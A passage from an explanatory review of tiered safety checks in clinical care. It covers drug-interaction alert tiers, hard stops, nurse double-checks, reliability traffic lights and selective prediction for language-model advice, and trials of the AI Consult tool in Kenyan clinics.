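| All interrupting interaction alerts accepted | 30.7% | 6.2% |

The new system also used a much longer list of interactions, so clinicians may have accepted a smaller share of alerts because more of them were trivial. Consistent with this, they changed prescriptions about equally often under both systems, accepting about 0.6 alerts per 100 orders before the change and 0.7 after it.

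Researchers tested this explanation by comparing alerts for the same drug pairs in both systems. If the longer list were the only cause, clinicians would have accepted alerts for each pair as often as before.

| Drug pair | Tier in old system | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin and tizanidine | Top | 100% | 21.6% |
| Clarithromycin and simvastatin | Top | 100% | 18.0% |
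| Erythromycin and simvastatin | Top | 100% | 15.6% |
| Citalopram and omeprazole | Middle | 29.6% | 8.9% |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | Middle | 20.6% | 5.8% |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | Middle | 31.7% | 17.9% |

Acceptance fell for all six pairs, so the longer list cannot fully explain the drop. The middle-tier pairs provide stronger evidence about attention because clinicians could override those alerts in both systems.

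But comparing the same pairs controls only for the drugs, and several other things changed on the same day. The old software showed an alert as soon as the clinician selected a drug. The new system waited until she signed the order, when she had done more work and may have been more committed to her choice. It could also show several alerts together and let her dismiss them all with one click, without giving a reason. Any of these changes could have lowered acceptance even if the tiers had stayed the same.

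The researchers thought the weaker tiers were probably the main cause, partly because of earlier results from Paterno and colleagues. Those results came from two hospitals that also differed in other ways, so they are not conclusive.

#### How much was alert fatigue?

In March 2016, Brigham and Women's switched off the lowest tier, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% in the top tier and from 6.9% to 9.2% in the middle tier. This suggests that alert fatigue reduced acceptance but explained little of the earlier fall.

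It was a weak test, though, because clinicians also received warnings about allergies, doses and other problems. Total medication alerts fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders, compared with about 9 under the old system. Clinicians who had stopped taking alerts seriously might also need more than six months to trust them again.

Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, found a similarly small improvement at another medical centre. After the centre began showing only severe interaction alerts, the share of orders that triggered any medication alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. On these figures, the number of accepted alerts fell from roughly 3,300 to 2,900, although clinicians placed slightly more orders. Acceptance rates cannot show whether the loss of about 400 accepted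 alerts was unimportant or led to harm that they would have prevented.

### Were clinicians wrong to override the alerts?

Overriding an alert is sometimes correct, because the alert may be unsuitable for a particular patient. Acceptance rates also leave out some useful responses to an alert. In Paterno's data, an alert counted as accepted only if the clinician dropped one of the drugs, but the most common reason for overriding was "Will monitor as recommended". A clinician who kept both drugs and ordered the recommended blood tests would therefore count as rejecting the advice.

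The reasons clinicians recorded for overriding alerts aren't reliable either. They chose "Will adjust dose as recommended" 27 times when overriding alerts about the painkiller tramadol and the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine, but when Paterno reproduced the alert, it didn't recommend a dose change.

Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined patients' records to judge whether clinicians had been right to override alerts. Over a year, clinicians at an academic health centre overrode 95.7% of 16,011 high-priority alerts. They overrode 193 (87.3%) of the alerts for the most severe interactions. These alerts had previously been hard stops.

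Reviewers considered only one of those 193 overrides appropriate. They also judged a sample of 371 overrides of other high-priority alerts and found 68.7% appropriate. The published overall figure of 45.4% gives far too much weight to the rare top-tier alerts, because the reviewers examined all of them but only a small sample of the rest. If the sample was representative, about two thirds of all the overrides were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) found almost the same share, 68.2%, in a sample from primary care.

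These results support treating the tiers differently. A hard stop for the most severe interactions would have prevented 192 inappropriate orders and blocked one appropriate order. Hard stops for the other high-priority alerts would have blocked about two appropriate orders for every inappropriate one they prevented.

Overrides also led to some harm. Edrees and colleagues found 29 adverse drug events among the 423 reviewed overrides after which patients received the drugs. The rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones. If the whole difference came from the quality of the decisions, preventing 20 inappropriate overrides would avoid about one adverse event. The true benefit could be smaller, because nearly all overrides for the most dangerous drug pairs were inappropriate, and patients who received these drugs may have differed in other ways.

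#### When the top tier is too large

An alert labeled "very severe" isn't always useful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe alerts between 2019 and 2021. The override rate was almost the same for Edrees and colleagues' most severe alerts, but here most of the overrides seem to have been reasonable, because pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2% of those they reviewed.

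Nearly half of the alerts warned about prescribing a newer blood thinner, such as apixaban, together with low molecular weight heparin, an injected blood thinner. Some false alarms occurred because the software checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period, and others because it did not account for patient details such as ECG results.

There is also no standard way to assign the tiers. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. According to the paper, companies that sell interaction lists rate each drug pair for a generic situation because they do not have the patient's details. Their ratings can conflict. When Paterno checked tramadol and cyclobenzaprine in two reference sources, one listed no interaction and the other listed a major one.

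#### Did alerts improve patients' health?

Most research on drug alerts measures prescribing. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58. Only about one study in seven reported patient outcomes, but most of those found a benefit. In one randomised trial, interaction alerts reduced high-risk drug combinations and shortened stays in intensive care.

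Most of the studies had serious weaknesses, such as not accounting for seasonal changes. The review compared types of alert rather than ways of tiering them, so it supports alerts in general more than it supports tiers.

### A near-hard stop that delayed treatment

A randomised trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia showed that strong alerts can be both effective and dangerous. It concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to either standard practice or a nearly hard stop, an alert they could bypass only with extra effort.

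Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 near-hard stops (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts in the other group (13.5%). But treatment was delayed for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately (two the antibiotic and two warfarin). Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because of these delays, although none of the four patients came to harm.

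If the near-hard stop had worked only as well as standard practice, clinicians would have reordered the drug after about 85 more of those 194 alerts. The trial therefore recorded one delayed treatment for about every 21 orders that the near-hard stop prevented. If preventing 20 orders avoids one adverse event, as in the rough estimate from Edrees and colleagues' data, the near-hard stop would have avoided about four adverse events and caused four harmless delays. The true balance could be quite different, because that estimate comes from other drugs and the delays could have been dangerous.

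The hard stop may have been the wrong tier for this pair of drugs. Partners put the same pair in its middle tier, where clinicians could prescribe both drugs if they gave a reason. Some clinicians in Paterno's study wrote that they had no reasonable alternative. A hard stop is safest for combinations that almost no patient needs, which was not true of this pair.

### Do two checkers catch more errors than one?

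Many hospitals also have a higher tier for high-risk medicines, where two nurses must check the medicine before a patient receives a dose. Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should stop requiring these double-checks.

Researchers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses, so a second nurse had to check each of these without hearing the first nurse's answer. Only 1% of these doses got an independent check. For 93%, the nurses shared information, which may have led the second nurse to repeat any mistake by the first.

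Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed a required double-check and 71 when they did not. An error was any departure, other than in timing, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The comparison is imprecise because nurses skipped or failed to finish the check for only 231 doses. After adjustment, the results were compatible with double-checks doing anything from reducing the odds of an error by about a third to increasing them by about a fifth.

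Errors were about twice as common among medicines that required a double-check (72 per 100 doses) as among the others (35 per 100). The hospital therefore seems to have put the more error-prone medicines in the higher tier, but the extra check gave them no measurable protection.

#### Independent checks in a simulation

Westbrook's team then tested independent checks in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses and planted errors. Nurses caught 66% of the errors when checking alone and 78% when two checked independently. If each nurse had a separate 66% chance of catching an error, two would catch about 89%, so the second nurse added about half the expected gain.

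Some errors are probably hard for any nurse to spot. Nurses may also try less hard when someone else shares the responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. Westbrook stresses that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when checking in pairs than when checking alone. This figure appears to describe individual nurses, since the two nurses in a pair together caught more errors than a single nurse did.

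The benefit of a second checker depended on the nurses' experience. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63% with one checker to 83% with two. Among less experienced nurses, it was 73% with one and 67% with two, but the difference was not statistically significant. Independent checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and Westbrook reports that most nurses considered it impractical on a busy ward.

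#### Should hospitals stop double-checking?

Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, the unit found no significant increase in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring, but reported errors are a poor measure here because a second nurse who no longer checks a dose cannot notice and report a mistake.

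*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say whether double-checks work. A recorded check may not have been independent or careful, according to another review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. Common obstacles to double-checking include interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

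PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* instead argues that a few independent checks at the most vulnerable points would probably work better than a large number everywhere, which is essentially the case for tiers. It adds that only two of the studies in the review it discusses tested selective checking. The simulation gives the argument some support, but the Sydney hospital shows how easily a policy of independent checks can turn into something else.

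### Which lessons apply to language models?

The clearest lesson is to keep the top tier small, but some schemes for language models could make it large. Akgün and Akgün put every evidence claim in their highest tier, so a model that often cites guidelines could fill that tier with routine statements. Clinicians might then dismiss the warnings as they dismiss drug alerts. The same risk applies to systems that grade their own warnings, such as AI Consult, which uses green, yellow and red alerts.

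Assigning the tiers is harder with language models. A committee can rate a pair of drugs once and apply that rating to every patient, but a language model can write a new sentence each time, and each sentence needs its own rating. A model with access to the patient's record might avoid some of the false alarms that generic ratings cause, but it could also put dangerous advice in the wrong tier.

The acceptance rates for drug alerts do not apply to warnings on AI advice. A drug alert prompts a clinician to reconsider her own decision, whereas a warning on AI advice prompts her to doubt the AI's suggestion. She may find that easier because she has no stake in the suggestion, or harder because she has not worked out an alternative.

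A second reviewer of an AI draft has the same problem as the nurses in Sydney, because she can already see the proposed answer. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people verified automated decisions in a chemical plant. They checked less when they shared the task with a partner, and in one experiment two people together checked no more decisions than one person alone. A hospital that wants a real second check would have to ask the reviewer to work out the dose or diagnosis before seeing the draft, which takes more time.

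Hard stops are the easiest part to transfer to AI decision support because they act on the order, regardless of who suggested the drug. If a physician follows a model's advice to prescribe sildenafil to a patient on nitrates, the prescribing software will still block it. A similar rule could compare an apixaban dose with the patient's age and weight. But these rules only check orders, so they cannot catch a model's failure to recommend a drug or an urgent referral.

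## Do reliability labels on AI answers help clinicians reject the wrong ones?

Reliability labels show how likely each AI answer is to be wrong, unlike the severity tiers in drug alerts, which rank interactions by potential harm. In a randomised trial, physicians who saw such labels on a language model's advice scored higher than physicians who did not. It is unclear whether the labels helped them tell right advice from wrong or only made them more suspicious. Simpler displays of confidence have had mixed results. Hiding doubtful advice is also risky, because clinicians may take the absence of advice as reassurance.

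### The traffic-light trial

Qazi and colleagues had earlier shown that planted errors misled physicians with AI training. In June 2026, they reported testing a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases. They could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to the trial's registration, the researchers generated the recommendations in advance, so everyone who opened the recommendation for a given case saw the same text.

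When participants in the treatment group opened a recommendation, they also saw two cues. A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind them that the model makes mistakes. Below it, a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light showed how reliable the recommendation for that case was likely to be. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The final diagnosis counted heavily toward this score. It earned up to 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis, each correct finding for or against it, and each suitable next step earned one point, according to a copy of the registration published by Syfrah (2026).

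The average covers all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the cues made no difference to the other three, they raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, wrong advice lowered scores on flawed cases by about 28 points, so the cues might have prevented around half of that drop. This is a rough estimate, since the trials used different models and physicians, and the confidence interval is consistent with a gain of 3 to 28 points on the flawed cases.

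The trial's abstract does not report separate results for right and wrong advice, or how often the lights were accurate. The trial's registered aims include a comparison between the colours, which would help show how the cues worked.

### How the lights work and when they would fail

Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. Software averages the ratings and compares the result with ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical datasets.

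| Average confidence | Light |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy | Red |
| At or above its usual accuracy, but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If two models are 95% confident and the third is 60% confident, the average is 83%, which is below 85%, so the light is red. If the third model is 70% confident, the average is 87% and the light is orange. The average can therefore hide one model's low confidence unless it is low enough to pull the average below 85%. The light is green only when all three models are completely confident. This should make green lights on wrong answers rare, but many right answers, and some wrong ones, would get an orange light.

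Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes. If each model independently accepted a wrong answer in 10% of cases, all three would be wrong in one case in 1,000. If they all made the same mistakes, all three would be wrong in one case in ten, and the light would fail to flag the error every time. GPT-5.1 also helps to rate advice from ChatGPT-5.1, so at least one rater is likely to make the same mistakes as the adviser.

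Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* describes a test in which language models blamed a patient's dry cough on an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug that often causes one, although the timeline in the case contradicted this. The models seem to have relied on a familiar association without checking that the patient started the drug before the cough began. Similarly, if all three raters associate HIV with prompt treatment and overlook the exception for cryptococcal infection, they could rate the advice to start HIV drugs today orange or even green.

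The errors the researchers planted may have been easier for the lights to detect than real ones, because the models were rating mistakes they might never have made. In ordinary use, the advising model would be rating an answer it had already chosen, and the other models might have chosen the same one. A hospital would need to test the lights on the model's own errors before relying on the lights.

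A red light would also be less likely to mark a real error in a hospital, where errors are less common than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When half of the answers are wrong, 89% of red lights mark real errors. When 5% are wrong, only 30% do, and the false alarms could cause alert fatigue.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Because half of the advice was wrong, the cues could have raised scores without helping physicians recognise errors. Suppose physicians would diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, and the cues made them ignore an extra 20% of the AI's advice, chosen at random. In 100 cases like those in the trial, they would ignore ten more wrong recommendations and ten more right ones. They would gain seven correct diagnoses by ignoring the wrong recommendations and lose three by ignoring the right ones, a net gain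 of four.

The same suspicion would do harm if the AI were wrong in only ten cases out of 100. Physicians would then ignore two wrong recommendations and 18 right ones, gaining 1.4 correct diagnoses but losing 5.4. The trial's result is therefore compatible both with cues that improve physicians' judgement and with cues that would make diagnoses worse in ordinary practice.

A group shown random lights, like the group with shuffled tiers in the simulation proposed above, would help to distinguish these explanations, but the trial had none. It also had no group that saw wrong advice with a green light, so it cannot show how much damage a mistaken green light does. The trial used written cases, so it did not measure patient outcomes.

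The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear whether the accuracy figure contributed anything. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance to 272 participants, whom the abstract does not identify as clinicians. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. This suggests that the lights were the more useful cue in the trial.

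A record of a model's answers on similar cases could also reveal mistakes that every model shares, because it depends on whether past answers were right, not on whether other models agree. But someone has to find those cases and check the answers, and the cases have to be similar in the ways that affect the answer. A model might appear to have an excellent record on patients with HIV but have only two or three recorded cases of patients who also have a cryptococcal infection.

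### Confidence and uncertainty displays

Physicians need some help of this kind because they are poor at recognising wrong advice on their own. In the experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues, physicians correctly judged 87 of the 100 AI lists that included the right diagnosis, but only 36 of the 100 that did not. One remedy the researchers suggested was a separate AI system to indicate when to rely on the first, and the traffic lights are a version of this.

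Clinicians can still accept wrong AI answers when they are shown the AI's uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), five medical experts looked at images of blood cells along with an AI system's classification and uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses.

The uncertainty score depends on how well the system can reconstruct an image from the features it uses for classification. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from the training data, especially if the errors affect features that matter to the classification. A randomly chosen wrong classification had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one about 93% of the time on the full set of blood cell images, and 79% of the time on retinal scans.

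The experts faced a harder test than these figures imply, because half of the wrong classifications they saw had low uncertainty scores, which wrongly suggested that the classifications were reliable. Wang and colleagues do not report agreement separately for wrong classifications with high and low scores, and no group worked without scores, so the study cannot show whether the scores reduced or increased over-reliance.

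The researchers then showed the experts which parts of each image had made the system uncertain. The experts tended to become more confident in right classifications and less confident in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. For wrong classifications with low scores, the effect was mixed, and confidence rose in four of the 15 responses. In all four, the experts explained that the system's uncertainty matched their own. Clinicians may therefore be reassured about a wrong answer when they and the system find the same things difficult.

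*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a framework for scoring an AI system's confidence in its diagnoses reduced the share that clinicians overrode from 88% to 33%. Clinicians overrode only 1.7% of the diagnoses with confidence scores of 90% to 99%. If those scores were accurate, about 5% of these diagnoses were wrong, so clinicians could have rejected at most about a third of the errors. A high score can thus make clinicians accept nearly every diagnosis, even though the score implies that some are wrong.

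Low confidence makes people less likely to accept an AI's answer, but it may not improve their decisions either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research, not specific to clinicians, in which cautious wording made people accept fewer AI answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. In another study it cites, people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so they had no better answer when its confidence was low. A red light on the advice about HIV drugs would help a physician who knew about the exception or had time to look it up. Otherwise, she might delay treatment for the wrong patients.

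Clinicians' own confidence is a poor way to judge these displays. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people planning nurses' shifts felt less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* found that extra information about an AI tool did not significantly change physicians' confidence in their decisions or their views of the tool's effectiveness. Neither result shows whether the information helped people reject wrong advice.

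### Withholding doubtful advice

Some researchers propose hiding advice when the AI is unsure of it, a method called selective prediction. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that answer questions about medical images, suggests showing clinicians only the recommendations above a confidence threshold. Clinicians would then have fewer suggestions to verify and see fewer confident mistakes.

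Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, used a model to sort orthopaedic notes into diagnostic categories. It was right for 71.5% of 5,000 patient records. When software filtered out cases with low confidence, weak evidence or language problems, 72.3% of the records remained, and the model was right for 84.4% of those. On these figures, the filter removed about 860 of the 1,425 errors, along with about 520 right answers, and missed about 560 errors.

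More accurate models will not necessarily be better at filtering out wrong answers. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites research in which medical language models that diagnosed well did not reliably abstain when they should have. It also considers having the model ask for missing information about the patient instead of answering or deferring to a clinician. For the patient with HIV, a question about other infections might be more useful than a low score or no answer.

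Tests on records also leave out the clinician, and researchers usually assume that when an AI system withholds its advice, clinicians decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states, who treated fictionalised versions of real patients with acute respiratory failure (severe difficulty breathing). Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none.

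Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a separate prediction for each disease. One randomly assigned group saw all the predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The correct ones made up about 11% of the withheld predictions. The results below cover only the diseases for which the system would withhold its prediction.

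| Measure | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. When a patient had a disease, clinicians missed the treatment about as often with no prediction as with a prediction, usually wrong, that the disease was unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent. For these patients, missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unneeded one.

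That explanation does not fit all the results. If clinicians had simply taken a missing prediction to mean "no disease", they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI, but the rates were almost identical. The predictions they could see may have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

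The problem occurred even though clinicians had to tick a box, before seeing any withheld predictions, confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted the disease and that they should make their own assessment. Previous experience with decision support may help more. Among clinicians who had used it before, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among the others. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also tended to be older and included more physicians.

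The experiment also gave withholding an unrealistic advantage. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide, so no wrong prediction got through. A real filter would miss some errors, and clinicians might trust those errors more because they had passed the filter.

### What does the absence of a warning imply?

Psychologists have found this effect with news stories. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. A reader may assume that someone has checked an unmarked story and found it accurate, when nobody has.

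Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* describes two online experiments with 6,739 US residents, who saw true and false headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Adding "Verified" tags to true stories eliminated the problem with warning labels, presumably because unmarked stories then looked unchecked instead of approved.

According to 1Cademy's *The implied truth effect*, a summary of the first experiment, warnings on some false headlines increased belief in the unmarked ones by almost a third as much as they reduced belief in the marked ones. At that ratio, warnings reduce overall belief in false headlines only if more than about a quarter of those headlines carry one. If the same ratio applied to AI advice, a system that flagged fewer than a quarter of its errors could lead clinicians to follow more of them than if it flagged none.

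Nobody seems to have tested the implied truth effect directly with clinicians who read AI advice. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is the closest parallel, but it concerned missing advice, whereas the implied truth effect concerns advice shown without a warning. Clinicians could be less susceptible than headline readers because they can check the advice against their medical knowledge, or more susceptible because they expect a hospital to have tested its software.

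The traffic lights partly avoid the problem by marking every answer with a colour. But a physician who has seen several red lights may still take an orange one as approval, although the trial's registration describes orange as a signal to stay vigilant. Researchers could test this by showing one group of clinicians wrong answers marked red or orange, and another group the same answers without lights. If the first group accepted the orange-marked answers more often than the second group accepted those answers unmarked, the orange lights would be giving false reassurance.

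## Do patients fare better under tiered AI systems?

Patients under tiered AI systems have done about as well as other patients, or somewhat better, but no trial has shown that the tiers were the reason. The best evidence about language models comes from clinics in Kenya, where a model grades its own warnings. The largest trial of tiered human checking took place in Swedish breast screening, where an AI score determines how many radiologists read each scan.

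### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training and diagnoses and prescribes on her own. The clinics use decision support software called AI Consult. Whenever the clinical officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to the language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

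- Green is a tick that means the model found no problem.
- Yellow is a bell icon for a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for a safety-critical concern. She must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

In AI Consult, the model checks the clinician's work and the tier sets how forcefully the software interrupts, whereas in most of the proposed schemes the tier sets how closely a person checks the AI's work. A red alert means that the model rated the clinician's mistake as serious, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to be wrong.

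The model can also assign too low a tier. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert advised the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. The alert may have helped this child greatly, but it was optional, and a busier clinician might not have opened it.

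### Fewer errors in 40,000 visits

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After a one-month settling-in period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

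Errors were common in both groups. The results imply that AI Consult reduced the share of visits with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29% and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

The true improvement in care may be smaller than measured, because the panel judged care only from clinicians' notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The panel's physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors (Fleiss' kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

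#### Did the colours match the errors?

The colours did track errors in diagnosis and treatment. The table shows how often the panel found an error, by the last colour that AI Consult gave for that part of the visit. (For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and recorded the colours they would have seen.)

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
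|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

However, a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error, so a clinician who took green as approval would often be mistaken. The colours also didn't show which visits had errors in the choice of medical tests. The panel found such errors in 29% of red visits, 33% of yellow ones and 31% of green ones.

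Red alerts, the top tier, were also very common. At the start of the study, 45% of visits by clinicians with AI Consult had at least one red alert when the model first checked a part of the record. By comparison, the tiered drug alerts at Partners HealthCare produced about one hard stop a year for every 20 clinicians. Some of Penda's clinicians complained of alert fatigue.

Clinicians often left the problems behind red alerts unresolved. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert still in place, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of these visits fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

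The reduction in treatment errors grew over the same period, from 4% (not statistically significant) to the 13% in the main results. A compulsory pop-up therefore seems to have achieved little by itself. But the early alerts were slow and sometimes failed to appear, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from coaching rather than better software.

Clinicians with AI Consult also seem to have learned from it. By the end of the study, the share of their visits that triggered a red alert on a first check had fallen from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for the other clinicians.

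#### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and five about other patients. One patient died in each group.

The patient in the AI Consult group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels. The software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because this happened early in the study, when red alerts did not appear reliably and the software did not record whether clinicians acknowledged them.

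The other patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult was running silently, so the clinician could not see its red alerts about examining the heart and lungs more closely.

Korom and colleagues report that both deaths were potentially preventable if clinicians had used AI Consult correctly. The red colour of the alerts is weak evidence of this on its own, because nearly half of all visits triggered a red alert. Many deaths would therefore follow one even if the colours were unrelated to danger. The content of the alerts is stronger evidence, because it addressed each patient's most worrying symptoms. Even so, nobody knows whether acting on the alerts would have saved either patient.

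The reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice caused harm, though some harm may not appear in safety reports. In three cases, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

### A trial of patient outcomes

The 2025 study found no clear difference in how patients felt. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

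*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), tested the effect on patients more rigorously. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit, and physicians decided whether each problem counted as a treatment failure. A treatment failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, or an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

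Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with effects from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

#### Why did adjustment reverse the result?

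Before adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI Consult. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a simple comparison of the two groups will make AI Consult look worse than it is.

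An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic. Its overall failure rate is still higher, because three quarters of its patients attend the clinic where failures are more common.

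Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, but their estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. These estimates are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the average. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it depends on how well the model removed the imbalance between the groups. That would matter less if the groups had been similar to begin with.

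#### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

The panel of Kenyan physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness.

Better decisions may have had little effect on outcomes because many patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, gives this explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care, whom a mistake might have harmed most.

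The trial may also have been too small to detect a real benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 23% reduction would require about 20,000 patients per group, based on the usual sample-size formula and the trial's allowance for clustering.

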